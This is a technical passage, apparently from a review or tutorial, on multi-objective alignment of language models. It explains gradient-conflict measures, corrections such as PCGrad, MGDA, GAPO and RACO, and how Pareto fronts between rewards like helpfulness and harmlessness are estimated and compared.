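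- The gradients are opposed, meaning that their cosine is negative.
- One gradient is much larger than the other.
- The curvature is high, meaning that the gradient changes quickly along the update.

Size matters because a much longer gradient can dominate the sum. If the helpfulness gradient in the example is three times as long, (3, 6), the cosine is still −0.32, but the sum is now (4, 5), which raises helpfulness by 42 and lowers concision by 1. Curvature makes this worse because estimates based on a gradient are accurate only for tiny steps. Where curvature is high, a step of realistic size improves the dominant task less than estimated and harms the other task more.

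Their remedy, PCGrad, leaves the gradients alone if the cosine is zero or positive. If it is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) × g₂

and likewise for g₂. In the example this gives (4.5, 4.5) and (1.2, −0.6). Their sum, (5.7, 3.9), raises helpfulness by 40.5 and concision by 1.8.

Yu and colleagues also proved when one PCGrad step leaves a lower total loss than an ordinary step. The curvature and the step size must be large enough, and the cosine must be at or below −Φ, where

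Φ = 2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²).

Φ is 1 when the gradients have equal lengths and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge. Gradients of equal length must point in exactly opposite directions to meet the condition, while very unequal ones need to be only slightly opposed. In the lopsided example Φ is 0.40, so the cosine would have to be −0.40 or lower, but it is −0.32. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad may still help there, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

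This diagnosis concerns poor optimization. In the paper's main illustration, each task's loss forms a deep valley, and the best solutions lie where the two valleys meet. Adam, a widely used optimizer, stalls in one valley before reaching those solutions. The gradients conflict where Adam stalls, even though a solution that serves both tasks exists.

### Testing whether both scores can still rise

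A second line of work asks directly whether any small update would improve every dimension. If none exists, the policy is *Pareto stationary*. The test comes from the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri published in 2012 and which Sener and Koltun brought to deep learning in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018). MGDA looks for the shortest weighted average of the gradients:

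minimize ‖α₁g₁ + α₂g₂‖², with α₁ + α₂ = 1 and neither weight negative.

If the shortest average has length zero, the gradients cancel and the policy is Pareto stationary. Otherwise, the average is an update that improves every dimension. For the original gradients (1, 2) and (1, −1), the shortest average is one third of the first plus two thirds of the second, which is (1, 0). This update raises each score by 1.

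Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that, for very small steps, MGDA improves all dimensions with non-zero weights by the same amount. Equal gains are a drawback when one dimension is nearly as good as it can get and another still has much room to improve. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) describes MGDA as conservative and says that it often learns much more slowly than other methods.

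A policy on the Pareto front must pass the stationarity test if no budget binds it, but a policy can also pass without being on the front. Because neural networks have uneven landscapes, a policy can get stuck where no small step improves both scores, even though a policy further away may be better on both. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) compares this to a local minimum in ordinary training, and notes that the methods it surveys can guarantee only stationarity for such networks. The test is therefore better at ruling out a genuine trade-off at the current policy than at showing that one exists.

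A KL budget complicates the test further. Suppose that warmth and factual accuracy share a fixed budget, as in the earlier example, and depend on separate parameters. Their gradients are then at right angles, and an update along their sum would raise both scores. But once the policy uses its whole budget optimally, that update would exceed the cap. A developer can't detect this from the two reward gradients alone and has to include the gradient of the KL divergence as a third vector.

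### Why measured cosines are close to zero

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Their cosine averages 0 and has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, where n is the number of parameters, which is roughly 0.00001 for a model with 7 billion parameters. Real gradients are not random directions, so a developer can't use this figure as a significance test. It does mean that a cosine near zero is unremarkable, and that a value such as −0.05 may reflect a real pattern, even though it would look negligible as a correlation between scores. The sign alone is weak evidence of a trade-off, because when two parts of the reward are unrelated, about half of all batches will give a negative cosine by chance.

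Sampling noise pulls the cosine towards zero as well. A developer never sees the exact gradient, only an estimate from a batch of responses. Suppose the true gradients each have a squared length of 1 and a cosine of −0.5. The noise in each estimate is independent and has a squared length of 4, or four times the signal's energy. In a high-dimensional space the noise terms are nearly at right angles to the gradients and to each other, so the product of the two estimates stays close to −0.5. But each estimate now has a squared length of 1 + 4 = 5. The measured cosine is therefore about

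−0.5 / (√5 × √5) = −0.1.

The developer would measure weak opposition between the gradients when the true opposition is strong. Noise energy is inversely proportional to batch size, so batches sixteen times larger would reduce it from 4 to 0.25 and give a measured value of about −0.4.

The developer can also estimate the shrinkage. Without noise, two gradients for the same dimension from separate batches would have a cosine of 1. Here it is 1/5 = 0.2, and dividing −0.1 by 0.2 recovers −0.5. The correction works only if the noise is independent. If the developer calculates the two dimensions' gradients from the same responses, they share much of their noise, which can push the cosine in either direction depending on how the two scores vary together in that batch.

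Another difficulty is that the optimizer rarely applies the raw gradient. Adam, for example, divides each entry by the typical size of its recent values. Suppose the gradients are (10, 1) for helpfulness and (−10, 1) for concision, with a cosine of −0.98. If recent values were about 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the rescaled updates are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), with a cosine of 0. But the concision update would change helpfulness by −10 + 1 = −9, so the cosine of 0 is misleading too. A safer way to predict the next step is to take the dot product of each reward dimension's raw gradient with the update the optimizer applies. Rescaling can also undo PCGrad's correction, because Yu and colleagues pass the corrected gradient to Adam, and the rescaled update may again lower one of the scores.

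Even a perfectly measured cosine may not reveal every trade-off, because one dimension can decline during joint training without strong gradient conflict, as accuracy did in one of Lu and Jiang's experiments on mathematics problems.

### Conflict in individual attention heads

A cosine over all parameters can hide opposition in one part of a model behind agreement in another. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, therefore measured it separately for each *attention head*, a small component that determines which earlier words the model draws on at each point in a text. They used 500 harmful prompts to calculate a gradient for safety and 500 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, to calculate one for general ability. Each head received the score

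O = (1 − cos) / 2,

which runs from 0 for identical directions to 1 for opposite ones. A score of 0.5 means right angles.

The researchers switched off each head to measure how much general ability depends on it, then multiplied that measure by O. They sorted the heads of three models by this score, divided them into quarters, and trained one quarter at a time on 10,000 safety examples. The table gives average scores over four tests of general ability and three of safety, each averaged over three runs.

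| Heads trained | Llama: ability, safety | Qwen: ability, safety | Mistral: ability, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.1, 67.2 | 76.9, 57.3 | 35.5, 50.1 |
| All | 36.8, 90.6 | 49.9, 88.7 | 26.1, 73.0 |
| Random quarter | 57.8, 94.4 | 70.5, 78.6 | 30.9, 66.1 |
| Highest-scoring quarter | 56.0, 91.8 | 54.8, 77.3 | 19.3, 70.2 |
| Lowest-scoring quarter | 61.3, 92.6 | 73.3, 81.5 | 32.5, 65.1 |

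In all three models, training the lowest-scoring quarter preserved more ability than training the highest-scoring quarter. It also made Llama and Qwen safer than training the highest-scoring quarter did, so the combined score clearly identified something useful in those models. It made Mistral less safe, so that comparison is harder to interpret.

The cosine explains only part of this result. When Cai and colleagues sorted the heads by O alone, the most conflicted quarter had average O scores of 0.57 to 0.63, which correspond to cosines of only −0.14 to −0.26. On Llama, MMLU accuracy was 53.6% after training that quarter and 53.1% after training the least conflicted quarter. Across the four quarters, the correlation between O and the overall ability lost per point of safety gained was between 0.62 and 0.96, but the correlation between O and the MMLU accuracy lost per point was between −0.13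 and 0.67. Each correlation is based on only four data points, so most of them could easily be due to chance.

Where the conflict appeared also depended on the questions. When the researchers used 100 mathematics problems instead of the MMLU questions, the lowest-scoring quarter was no longer the best to train in either of the two models tested. They suspect that switching off one head at a time underestimates how much step-by-step reasoning depends on each head.

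### Gradient correction in preference training

Li and colleagues applied MGDA to reinforcement learning with one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Because MGDA favours the dimension with the smallest gradient, their variant, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p. The starting model, a version of Mistral-7B, scored 2.3 for helpfulness and 1.8 for harmlessness. MGDA raised these scores to 7.3 and 5.9, and GAPO with p = 1 raised them to 7.5 and 7.9. Several methods improved both scores, so the starting model was evidently far from the Pareto front. The scores came from the same reward models used in training, but GAPO also did well in a separate comparison by GPT-4o.

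With p = 1, both gradients have length 1, and the shortest weighted average of two vectors of equal length gives each a weight of one half. So for two rewards, GAPO with p = 1 weights the normalized gradients equally, whatever their cosine. Its advantage over MGDA is evidence that unequal gradient sizes matter, but not that detecting opposed directions helps. To save memory, the researchers also used only the gradients of the model's last layer, which may not represent the rest of the network.

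A variant, P-GAPO, lets users set the weights on the normalized gradients. It did better than an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards at most of the balanced weights (0.4 and 0.6) and slightly worse at the extreme ones (0.2 and 0.8).

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on the conflict-averse method from 2021 instead. That method starts from the average gradient and searches within a limited distance of it for the update that most improves the worst-off dimension. The new version, RACO, starts from a gradient that uses the user's own weights. In language models, the correction to this gradient could overshoot. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, it emphasized the second dimension so much that it undid the user's choice. RACO therefore clips the correction so that each dimension's share is at most that dimension's assigned weight.

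The researchers tested RACO on summaries of Reddit posts, using 92,858 pairs labelled for quality and brevity. The better summary was the longer one in 60% of the pairs. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B at five weights, and RACO's estimated front lay outside those of an ordinary weighted loss and a third method, AMoPO. The results on safety data were less uniform. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-5.1 chose RACO's answers over those of the other two methods 47% to 71% of the time, depending on the model trained and the method compared.

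### Conflict in single training examples

Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, test for conflicts in single examples rather than whole batches. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. A pair is *reward-consistent* if the chosen response scores higher on every dimension. By this standard, they found that 60% of the pairs in HelpSteer2 were inconsistent for helpfulness and harmlessness. An earlier version of the paper, *Reward Consistency* (2025), put the figure at 40%, so the count is not very stable.

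Their main theorem says that adding a second dimension does not oppose the gradient of the first if and only if the pair is reward-consistent. It applies to a particular family of losses, which includes two methods called MODPO and SPO. In these losses the second reward enters only as a margin, and the push on each pair is proportional to

σ(−z) × (∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), π is the policy and ∇ is the gradient with respect to its parameters. The second reward appears only in z, which falls as the chosen response's lead on that reward grows. It can therefore make the push stronger or weaker but can never change its direction.

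At the start of training, with equal weights, the factor σ(−z) is 0.5 if the two responses tie on harmlessness. It rises to 0.88 if the chosen response leads by two points and falls to 0.12 if it trails by two. In the last case, the policy still moves towards the less harmless response, but by a smaller step. The theorem mostly restates how these losses work. It doesn't cover losses that give each dimension its own gradient, such as those in RACO, and it doesn't show that training on a consistent pair preserves harmlessness on other prompts. It also assumes that the reward models rank the responses correctly.

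The equivalence does not hold in three dimensions, although the proof sketches that extension. A large lead on the second dimension can outweigh a small deficit on the third, so the push can grow even for an inconsistent pair.

The experiments are more informative. Xu and colleagues took a model trained for harmlessness and then trained it for helpfulness on different selections of pairs from UltraFeedback. The table shows how often the model then responded harmlessly to harmful requests and how often GPT-4o preferred its answers to a baseline model's.

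| Training pairs | Harmless | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| All original pairs | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Inconsistent pairs only | 43.1% | 74.1% |
| Consistent pairs only | 91.0% | 43.4% |
| New consistent pairs | 84.4% | 71.1% |

Training only on the consistent original pairs preserved harmlessness but did little to improve helpfulness. The researchers suggest that this selection may have been too small, so either the pairs' consistency or the smaller amount of training could have preserved harmlessness.

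The last row is stronger evidence. For each prompt, the researchers sampled eight new responses and chose the consistent pair with the largest gap in helpfulness. Training on these pairs made the model almost as helpful as training on the original data did, but it lost 6 points of harmlessness instead of 34. Most of the original loss therefore came from an apparent trade-off. In another experiment, they selected pairs by their gap in average reward, with and without first removing inconsistent pairs. Removing the inconsistent pairs raised harmlessness from 94.0% to 96.3% and the helpful win rate from 70.1% to 77.0%.

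### Do plain weighted sums do as well?

Two groups challenged gradient correction in 2022. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They first traced a front with plain weighted sums, varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. Models trained for the same number of steps with PCGrad, MGDA and three other specialized methods all landed on that front. In most runs, the specialized methods barely changed the weights they gave the two languages, so they behaved much like weighted sums with fixed weights.

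Xin and colleagues attribute many reported gains to poor tuning of the baseline. Results varied six to seven times as much across three widely spaced learning rates as across repeated runs with different random seeds. A new method can therefore seem better only because its learning rate happened to suit it. Calculating separate gradients also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to 5. When the researchers used that time to train a deeper network instead, results improved for both languages.

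Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, using an even simpler baseline, the unweighted sum of the losses. Combined with standard techniques against overfitting and instability, this sum matched or beat the specialized optimizers on image tasks and in reinforcement learning, where PCGrad's reported gain was more than 30 percentage points. They suggest that gradient correction works partly as *regularization*, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. The evidence is mixed. When Xin and colleagues replaced Chinese with Romanian, for which they had far less data, the specialized methods did worse on new text than a well-chosen weighted sum.

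A trade-off in training loss may not appear on new text. In that Romanian experiment, the training losses formed a clear front, but the losses on new text did not, because a weighting of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 was best for both languages.

Defenders of gradient correction argue that weighted sums can miss parts of a front that bends inwards, and that the theorem that they can reach every point holds only for convex losses, which neural networks don't have. This is true in principle, but it made no visible difference in the translation experiments. Defenders also point out that tuning involves more settings as dimensions are added. In steps of 0.1, with every weight at least 0.1, there are 9 settings for two dimensions but 126 for five. An unweighted sum avoids that search, but it can't reflect a user's priorities.

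The most relevant reply is that preference training may differ from translation. RACO makes the right kind of comparison, between fronts over a range of weights, and the result favours the correction. However, the researchers adjusted the correction's strength for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, and a weighted sum has no such setting. They also proved that any point where RACO's training settles is a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, so its advantage must come from reaching a better stationary point or from getting further in the available time. Neither would mean that a weighted sum can't balance the two dimensions.

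### Does an improvement confirm the conflict?

If PCGrad improves a model, that does not by itself show that conflicting gradients were the problem, because a correction changes several things at once. For two dimensions, each of these methods produces a weighted sum of the original gradients. The table applies them to the lopsided example, with gradients of (3, 6) and (1, −1), and scales every update to the same length.

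| Method | Weight on concision relative to helpfulness | Change in helpfulness | Change in concision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | +6.6 | −0.2 |
| PCGrad | 2.3 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 4.7 | +3.9 | +0.8 |
| MGDA | 9.6 | +1.2 | +1.2 |

A developer who gave concision a weight of 2.3 would take the same step as PCGrad without calculating a cosine. Over a whole training run, however, PCGrad's weights can change from step to step. To test whether this matters, a developer can record PCGrad's average weights and train again with those weights fixed. If the improvement remains, it did not come from responding to conflict at each step.

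Correcting conflicting gradients may also help by limiting how much the model changes. In the attention-head experiments on Llama, training all heads reduced average ability to 36.8, and adding PCGrad raised it to 59.7 with almost the same safety. But training a random quarter of the heads raised it to 57.8 with higher safety. Training the quarter with the least conflict raised it to 61.3, so most of the recovery came from training fewer heads and only a few points from choosing them by conflict. On Qwen and Mistral, PCGrad preserved much more ability than ordinary training of all heads, but safety was 12 to 14 points lower, so it may have reached a different point on the same trade-off front.

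An improvement can still show that at least part of the loss was avoidable. If the corrected model beats, on both scores, the model trained on the best weighted sum, with the same starting model, KL budget and care in tuning, then the weighted sum's result was not on the Pareto front. This holds whether the improvement came from the direction of the update, the weights or the regularization.

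## How is the Pareto front estimated, and what does it prove?

The most direct way to look for a trade-off is to train many policies that favour different dimensions, score them on the same prompts, and keep those that no other policy dominates. Their scores form the estimated front. This takes far more compute than a correlation or a gradient cosine, but it measures what trained policies can do. An estimated front can show that a combination of scores is attainable, but is much weaker evidence that a combination is impossible.

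### Four ways to trace a front

The standard method is to train a separate policy from the same starting model at each point on a grid of weights, then plot each policy's average scores. In steps of 0.1, counting weights of zero, this takes 11 training runs for two dimensions and 286 for four. Rame, Couairon and colleagues note in *Rewarded soups* (2023) that a small change in the weights can change the resulting policy a lot, so a coarse grid may leave wide gaps between the plotted points.

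The developer can also sweep a constraint by maximizing one score while requiring the other to reach some minimum, then repeating the training with different minimums. In the earlier example, only the results (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) exist. No weighted sum selects (4, 4), but maximizing the first score while requiring at least 3 on the second does.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, turn this idea into a training method called MOPO, which learns from pairs of responses compared on each dimension. It maximizes the policy's win rate on a primary dimension, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the win rate on each secondary dimension above a minimum. Every minimum has a multiplier λ, which rises while the policy falls short. For one secondary dimension, the ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor proportional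 to

exp((p + λq) / τ),

where p and q are the response's win rates on the two dimensions and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. A weighted sum with weights of 1 and λ would give the same policy. If the policy can take any form, the constraint therefore saves the developer from searching for the right weight, but it doesn't reach results that weighted sums miss.

The choice of method matters more when the network can't represent every policy. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the *weighted Chebyshev* objective, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 10 for each extreme and 6 for the compromise, (4, 4), so the compromise is the best of the three under this objective. The paper's guarantee covers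 only Pareto stationarity, and the number of samples it requires depends on the smallest weight.

Weight interpolation needs far fewer training runs. Here "weights" means the network's parameters, not the importance of each reward. Researchers had already averaged the parameters of networks trained with supervised learning. Rame and colleagues extended the idea to networks trained on different rewards and called the results "rewarded soups". The method has three steps:

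1. Train one specialist for each reward, all from the same pre-trained model.
2. Average the specialists' parameters in different proportions, such as 70% of the helpfulness specialist and 30% of the concision specialist.
3. Score each averaged model and plot the results.

The method needs one training run per reward, however many points the developer wants on the front. It relies on the assumption that averaging two networks' parameters produces a network that scores at least as well as the average of their scores. Rame and colleagues found that this held for a range of tasks, and they attribute it to the networks starting from the same model, which keeps their parameters close together. It does not hold for networks trained from scratch.

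Agnihotri and colleagues prove that averaging parameters can still miss the best policy, using a counterexample with three possible answers that each earn a point on a different reward. In their small two-layer network, averaging the specialists in proportions a, b and c gives the answers internal scores of a², b² and c². To match the best policy for reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, these scores would have to rise in steps of 1/3. The proportions would then add up to at least √(1/3) + √(2/3) ≈ 1.39, but they must add up to 1. The counterexample doesn't show that averaging loses much in a large language model.

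Finally, a developer can train one model that takes the desired weights as input. The weights vary across training examples, so the model learns to adjust its responses to them. The developer then runs the model with many different weights and plots the scores. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) is similar, but puts desired reward scores in the prompt instead of weights. PARM trains a single reward model that takes the weights as input and steers another model's output as it writes. These methods avoid training a separate policy for every point. But if the model responds poorly to some weights or target scores, the estimated front will be too low there, even though a dedicated policy could do better.

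### Comparing fronts by hypervolume

Two estimated fronts often cross, so researchers summarize each one by its *hypervolume*. For two dimensions, this is the area that the front dominates, measured from a reference point that is worse than every result. Suppose three policies score (8, 3), (6, 6) and (2, 8) for helpfulness and concision, and the reference point is (0, 0). Each policy dominates a rectangle with one corner at the reference point, and the hypervolume is the area that the three rectangles cover together:

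- (8, 3) covers 8 × 3 = 24.
- (6, 6) adds a strip of 6 × (6 − 3) = 18.
- (2, 8) adds a strip of 2 × (8 − 6) = 4.

The total is 46. A fourth policy at (5, 5) would add nothing, because (6, 6) dominates it. One at (7, 5) would raise the total to 48.

*LLM-Based Evaluation Planning for Heterogeneous Optimization* (Ran, Brulin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general definition of hypervolume and notes that a comparison assumes the same reference point for every method. The choice of that shared point can still change which method scores higher. Measured from (0, 0), a front with points at (9, 1) and (1, 9) has a hypervolume of 17, and a single policy at (4, 4) has 16. Measured from (1, 1), the front has a hypervolume of 0 and the single policy has 9. A developer should therefore plot the fronts as well as report the hypervolume.

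Rame and colleagues used a reversed version, the area between the front and an ideal point, for which lower is better. They trained LLaMA-7B to write summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factuality. On news articles, a full sweep of reward weights did better than interpolation, scoring 0.340 against 0.367. On Reddit posts, interpolation did slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. Interpolation took only two training runs, so it came close to the sweep with much less compute.

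### Uncorrelated rewards compete for a fixed budget

A fixed KL budget can produce a downward-sloping front even if two rewards are unrelated, as the example of warmth and factual accuracy showed. A Gaussian model shows how large the effect is. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the two scores of the starting policy's responses are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. Each score has mean 0 and variance 1, and the KL budget is 2.

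As explained earlier, the best policy under a KL limit multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its weighted score. Write this factor as exp(t₁r₁ + t₂r₂), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For Gaussian scores, this reweighting leaves the variances and the correlation unchanged and moves only the averages:

- The average of r₁ rises by t₁ + ρt₂.
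- The average of r₂ rises by ρt₁ + t₂.
- The policy uses a KL of (t₁² + 2ρt₁t₂ + t₂²) / 2.

To optimize the first reward alone, set t₂ to 0. The KL is then t₁²/2, so a budget of 2 allows t₁ = 2, and the scores shift by (2, 2ρ). For equal weights, set both values to t. The KL is t²(1 + ρ), so t = √(2 / (1 + ρ)), and each score rises by

t(1 + ρ) = √(2(1 + ρ)).

The last column of the table gives the budget that would raise both scores by 2, which is 4 / (1 + ρ).

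| Correlation ρ | Shift when optimizing the first reward | Shift with equal weights | KL needed to raise both by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (2, 1) | (1.73, 1.73) | 2.7 |
| 0 | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) | 4 |
| −0.5 | (2, −1) | (1.00, 1.00) | 8 |

With uncorrelated rewards, the policy can raise one score by 2 standard deviations or both by 1.41, but not both by 2. So even uncorrelated rewards trade off under a limited budget. Positively correlated rewards do too, though less strongly, and the tradeoff disappears only when the correlation ρ is 1. Even when ρ is −0.5, both scores can still rise by a full standard deviation.

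Real scores are not exactly Gaussian, and they stop rising once the policy gives the best responses available. ρ also has to be the correlation within prompts, not one pooled across prompts. The formula is still a useful baseline, because if a developer finds a front of about the predicted shape, the budget is enough to explain it.

Developers often fix the penalty β in a weight sweep instead of the KL. In the same example, suppose ρ is 0 and β is 0.5. Training on the first reward alone gives (2, 0) and uses a KL of 2. Training with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gives only (1, 1), because the policy stops at a KL of 1. Averaging the two specialists' parameters gives the same point if log-probabilities change in proportion to the parameters. All the points from the sweep lie on a straight line between the specialists, so the compromises look worse than they would at a KL of 2. Fronts are therefore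 easier to interpret if every policy has used the same KL.

### Why a front should not bend inwards

Tossing a coin for each prompt to choose between two policies, A and B, gives the average of their scores, as in the earlier example. Unequal odds give all the other points on the straight line between their scores. This works because an average score is linear in the policy's probabilities. The attainable set of average scores is therefore *convex*, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as long as such mixtures count as policies.

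A KL cap doesn't change this, because the KL divergence of a mixture from the starting model is at most the weighted average of the two policies' divergences. If A and B both stay within the cap, so does any mixture of them.

The Pareto front of a convex set can't bend inwards. Suppose an estimated front shows policies at (8, 2), (4, 4) and (2, 8). An equal mix of the outer two scores (5, 5) on average, which beats the middle one on both scores. The middle policy is not on the Pareto front, so there should be a better way to train for that compromise. Unless measurement noise explains it, an inward bend is evidence that optimization failed.

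A toy problem from Agnihotri and colleagues illustrates this. The policy sees a number x and outputs a number y, both between 0 and 1. At x = 0, the two rewards are y² and −log(1 + y). Any weighted sum of these is highest at y = 0 or y = 1, so a weight sweep never chooses an output in between. If the second reward must be at least −0.405, the constrained method chooses y = 0.5, which scores (0.25, −0.405). But choosing y = 0 or y = 1 with equal probability scores (0.5, −0.35) on average, which is better on both rewards. So the constrained choice is on the front only if the policy must always give the same output for a given input.

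Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove convexity for a more general kind of decision problem. They assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and an endless series of steps in which later rewards count for less. Their result covers all *stationary* policies, which choose each action based only on the current state and may choose at random. They show that some stationary policy achieves the same average scores as tossing a coin at the start to choose between two policies, even though a stationary policy can't store the result of the toss.

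Language models usually write responses of limited length, without discounting, so the theorem doesn't apply to them as stated. But its conclusion is easier to reach for them, because the model's state is the prompt and all the text so far, which is enough to reproduce any mixture of policies one token at a time. If the opening of a response is much more likely under policy A than under policy B, the mixture will mostly continue it as A would.

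Convexity also means that every result on the front is optimal for some set of weights, but Lu and colleagues explain why weight sweeps still miss results. Without a KL penalty, the best policy for nearly any set of weights can always choose the same action in a given state. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which score (10, 0) and (0, 10) on the two rewards. The best policy always gives the first answer when the first reward's weight is 0.51, and always gives the second when it is 0.49. At 0.5, every mixture of the two is equally good, so training could end anywhere on the line between them.

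To fix this, they add a term that favours spreading probability over several actions. A KL penalty has a similar effect. If the starting policy gives each answer half the time and β is 1, a weight of 0.5 on the first reward gives (5, 5), 0.55 gives (7.3, 2.7) and 0.6 gives (8.8, 1.2). Small changes in the weights now produce the points in between.

Restricting the class of policies changes the conclusion. If a single network can't imitate a mixture of two specialists, its attainable set can have a real dent. A developer can still remove the dent by running both specialists and choosing between them at random.

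However, developers do not always want a mixture. A policy that fully answers half of all dangerous requests and refuses the rest may have good average scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, but few developers would release it. Convexity applies to averages, so a developer who needs every response to meet a minimum standard has to include that requirement in the definition of attainable results.

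### Fronts in recent experiments

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proposes PAMA, which builds on MGDA. To save compute, PAMA balances the advantages of the responses instead of their gradients. It also replaces negative advantages with zero. When applied to a single response, its formula reinforces the response only if it scored better than expected on every dimension, and in proportion to its smallest advantage.

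The researchers compared it with MGDA-UB, a version of MGDA that needs less computation, and with a weighted sum at one fixed setting. They report a single point for each method instead of a full front. In the smallest of their three tests, they trained GPT-2 (125 million parameters) to write long and positive film reviews. In the largest, they trained LLaMA-2 7B to write long and harmless answers. The table gives average rewards on test prompts.

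| Method | GPT-2: sentiment, length | LLaMA-2: harmlessness, length |
|---|---|---|
| MGDA-UB | 1.47, 1.19 | −0.28, 9.08 |
| Weighted sum | 1.62, 1.23 | −0.13, 5.35 |
| PAMA | 2.32, 1.42 | 0.44, 3.14 |

On GPT-2, PAMA did better than the weighted sum on both rewards, so the weighted sum had not reached the Pareto front. On LLaMA-2, PAMA had the highest harmlessness reward and the lowest length reward of the three results. None of the three dominates another, although He and Maghsudi call PAMA's result a favourable trade-off. A weighted sum with more weight on harmlessness might have reached the same point.

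The LLaMA-2 results contain an inward dent. Using PAMA for 63% of prompts and MGDA-UB for the other 37% would match the weighted sum's length reward of 5.35 and raise harmlessness from −0.13 to about 0.17, so the weighted sum seems to have fallen short of what was attainable. But He and Maghsudi trained each of the larger models with only one random seed, so an unlucky run could also explain the dent.

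Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO on more models and repeated each experiment five times. The table compares the main version of MOPO with PARM on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Starting model | PARM: helpful, harmless | MOPO: helpful, harmless |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| OpenChat-v3.5 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.47 |
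| Zephyr-7B | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.51 |

The standard deviations across runs range from 0.01 to 0.06. The 0.08 lead in helpfulness on Zephyr is more than five times its standard error, but the 0.01 lead on phi-1.5 could easily be chance. On Mistral, PARM was better on helpfulness and equal on harmlessness. The researchers report PARM's results at the weights that gave the highest rewards, which if anything favours PARM. But MOPO periodically replaces its reference model with a recent version of the policy, so its KL penalty doesn't limit the distance from the original model, and the comparison is not at a fixed KL budget.

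The same researchers trained Zephyr on rewards for helpfulness, humour and harmlessness. The helpfulness specialist scored 0.76, −0.42 and −0.23 on these rewards respectively, and the other two specialists were similarly lopsided. Choosing among the three specialists at random would give average scores of −0.28, −0.27 and −0.07. MOPO's compromise scored higher on all three rewards, at 0.39, 0.22 and 0.17, so the attainable set extends well beyond the flat surface that joins the specialists.

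They also plotted fronts for phi-1.5 by varying the minimum on the second dimension, and MOPO's front roughly matched or beat those of PARM and RiC. But each plotted point is an average over one group of similar test prompts, so some of the front's shape may come from differences between prompts, which no policy can change.

Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) compared weights more cleanly in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*. They trained a version of Alpaca 7B for helpfulness and harmlessness at several weight settings, adjusting β during each run to hold the KL divergence near 0.1. In the Gaussian example, a budget this tight would let a policy raise a single reward by only 0.45 standard deviations.

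The new method was designed to prepare a model for *best-of-N sampling*, in which the model writes N responses and a reward model selects the best one. Ordinary training on the weighted sum gave the better front when each model wrote a single response, but when each wrote four and the selection was based on either helpfulness or harmlessness, the new method's front lay outside the one from ordinary training.

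In a simplified version of their example, every response is a number y from 0 to 1, and the rewards are 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². A model that always answers 0.5 scores 0.75 on both rewards, however many responses it writes. A model that chooses 0 or 1 by a coin toss averages only 0.5 on each reward with a single response. But if it writes four, the chance that at least one is ideal for a given reward is 15/16, so best-of-four averages 0.94 on whichever reward is used to select the response. The position of the front therefore depends on how the developer will use the model, as well as on its parameters.

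### How far an estimated front can be trusted

Apart from measurement error, an estimated front is a lower bound on the Pareto front. Each point on it is attainable because some policy reached it, but the absence of points beyond it may only mean that nobody has found the right training method. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that the true front is unknown in real applications and that better data, algorithms or settings could improve on any result, so they define the front relative to a training procedure. A developer can also move an estimated front by changing which behavior is rewarded, as OpenAI did by training models to give safe partial answers instead of refusing outright.

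Measurement error can push the estimate in the other direction. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good policies, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error. The highest-scoring one will look about 1.9 standard errors better than it is. With 5 policies the exaggeration is about 1.2 standard errors, and with 100 it is about 2.5. A method tried at many settings can therefore appear to beat an equally good method tried only once.

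Noise can even create a front where there is no trade-off. If the errors on the two dimensions are independent, on average 3.6 of those 20 identical policies will appear undominated. Undominated points always slope downwards in two dimensions, so the plot will look like a small trade-off curve. A downward slope alone is therefore not evidence of conflict.

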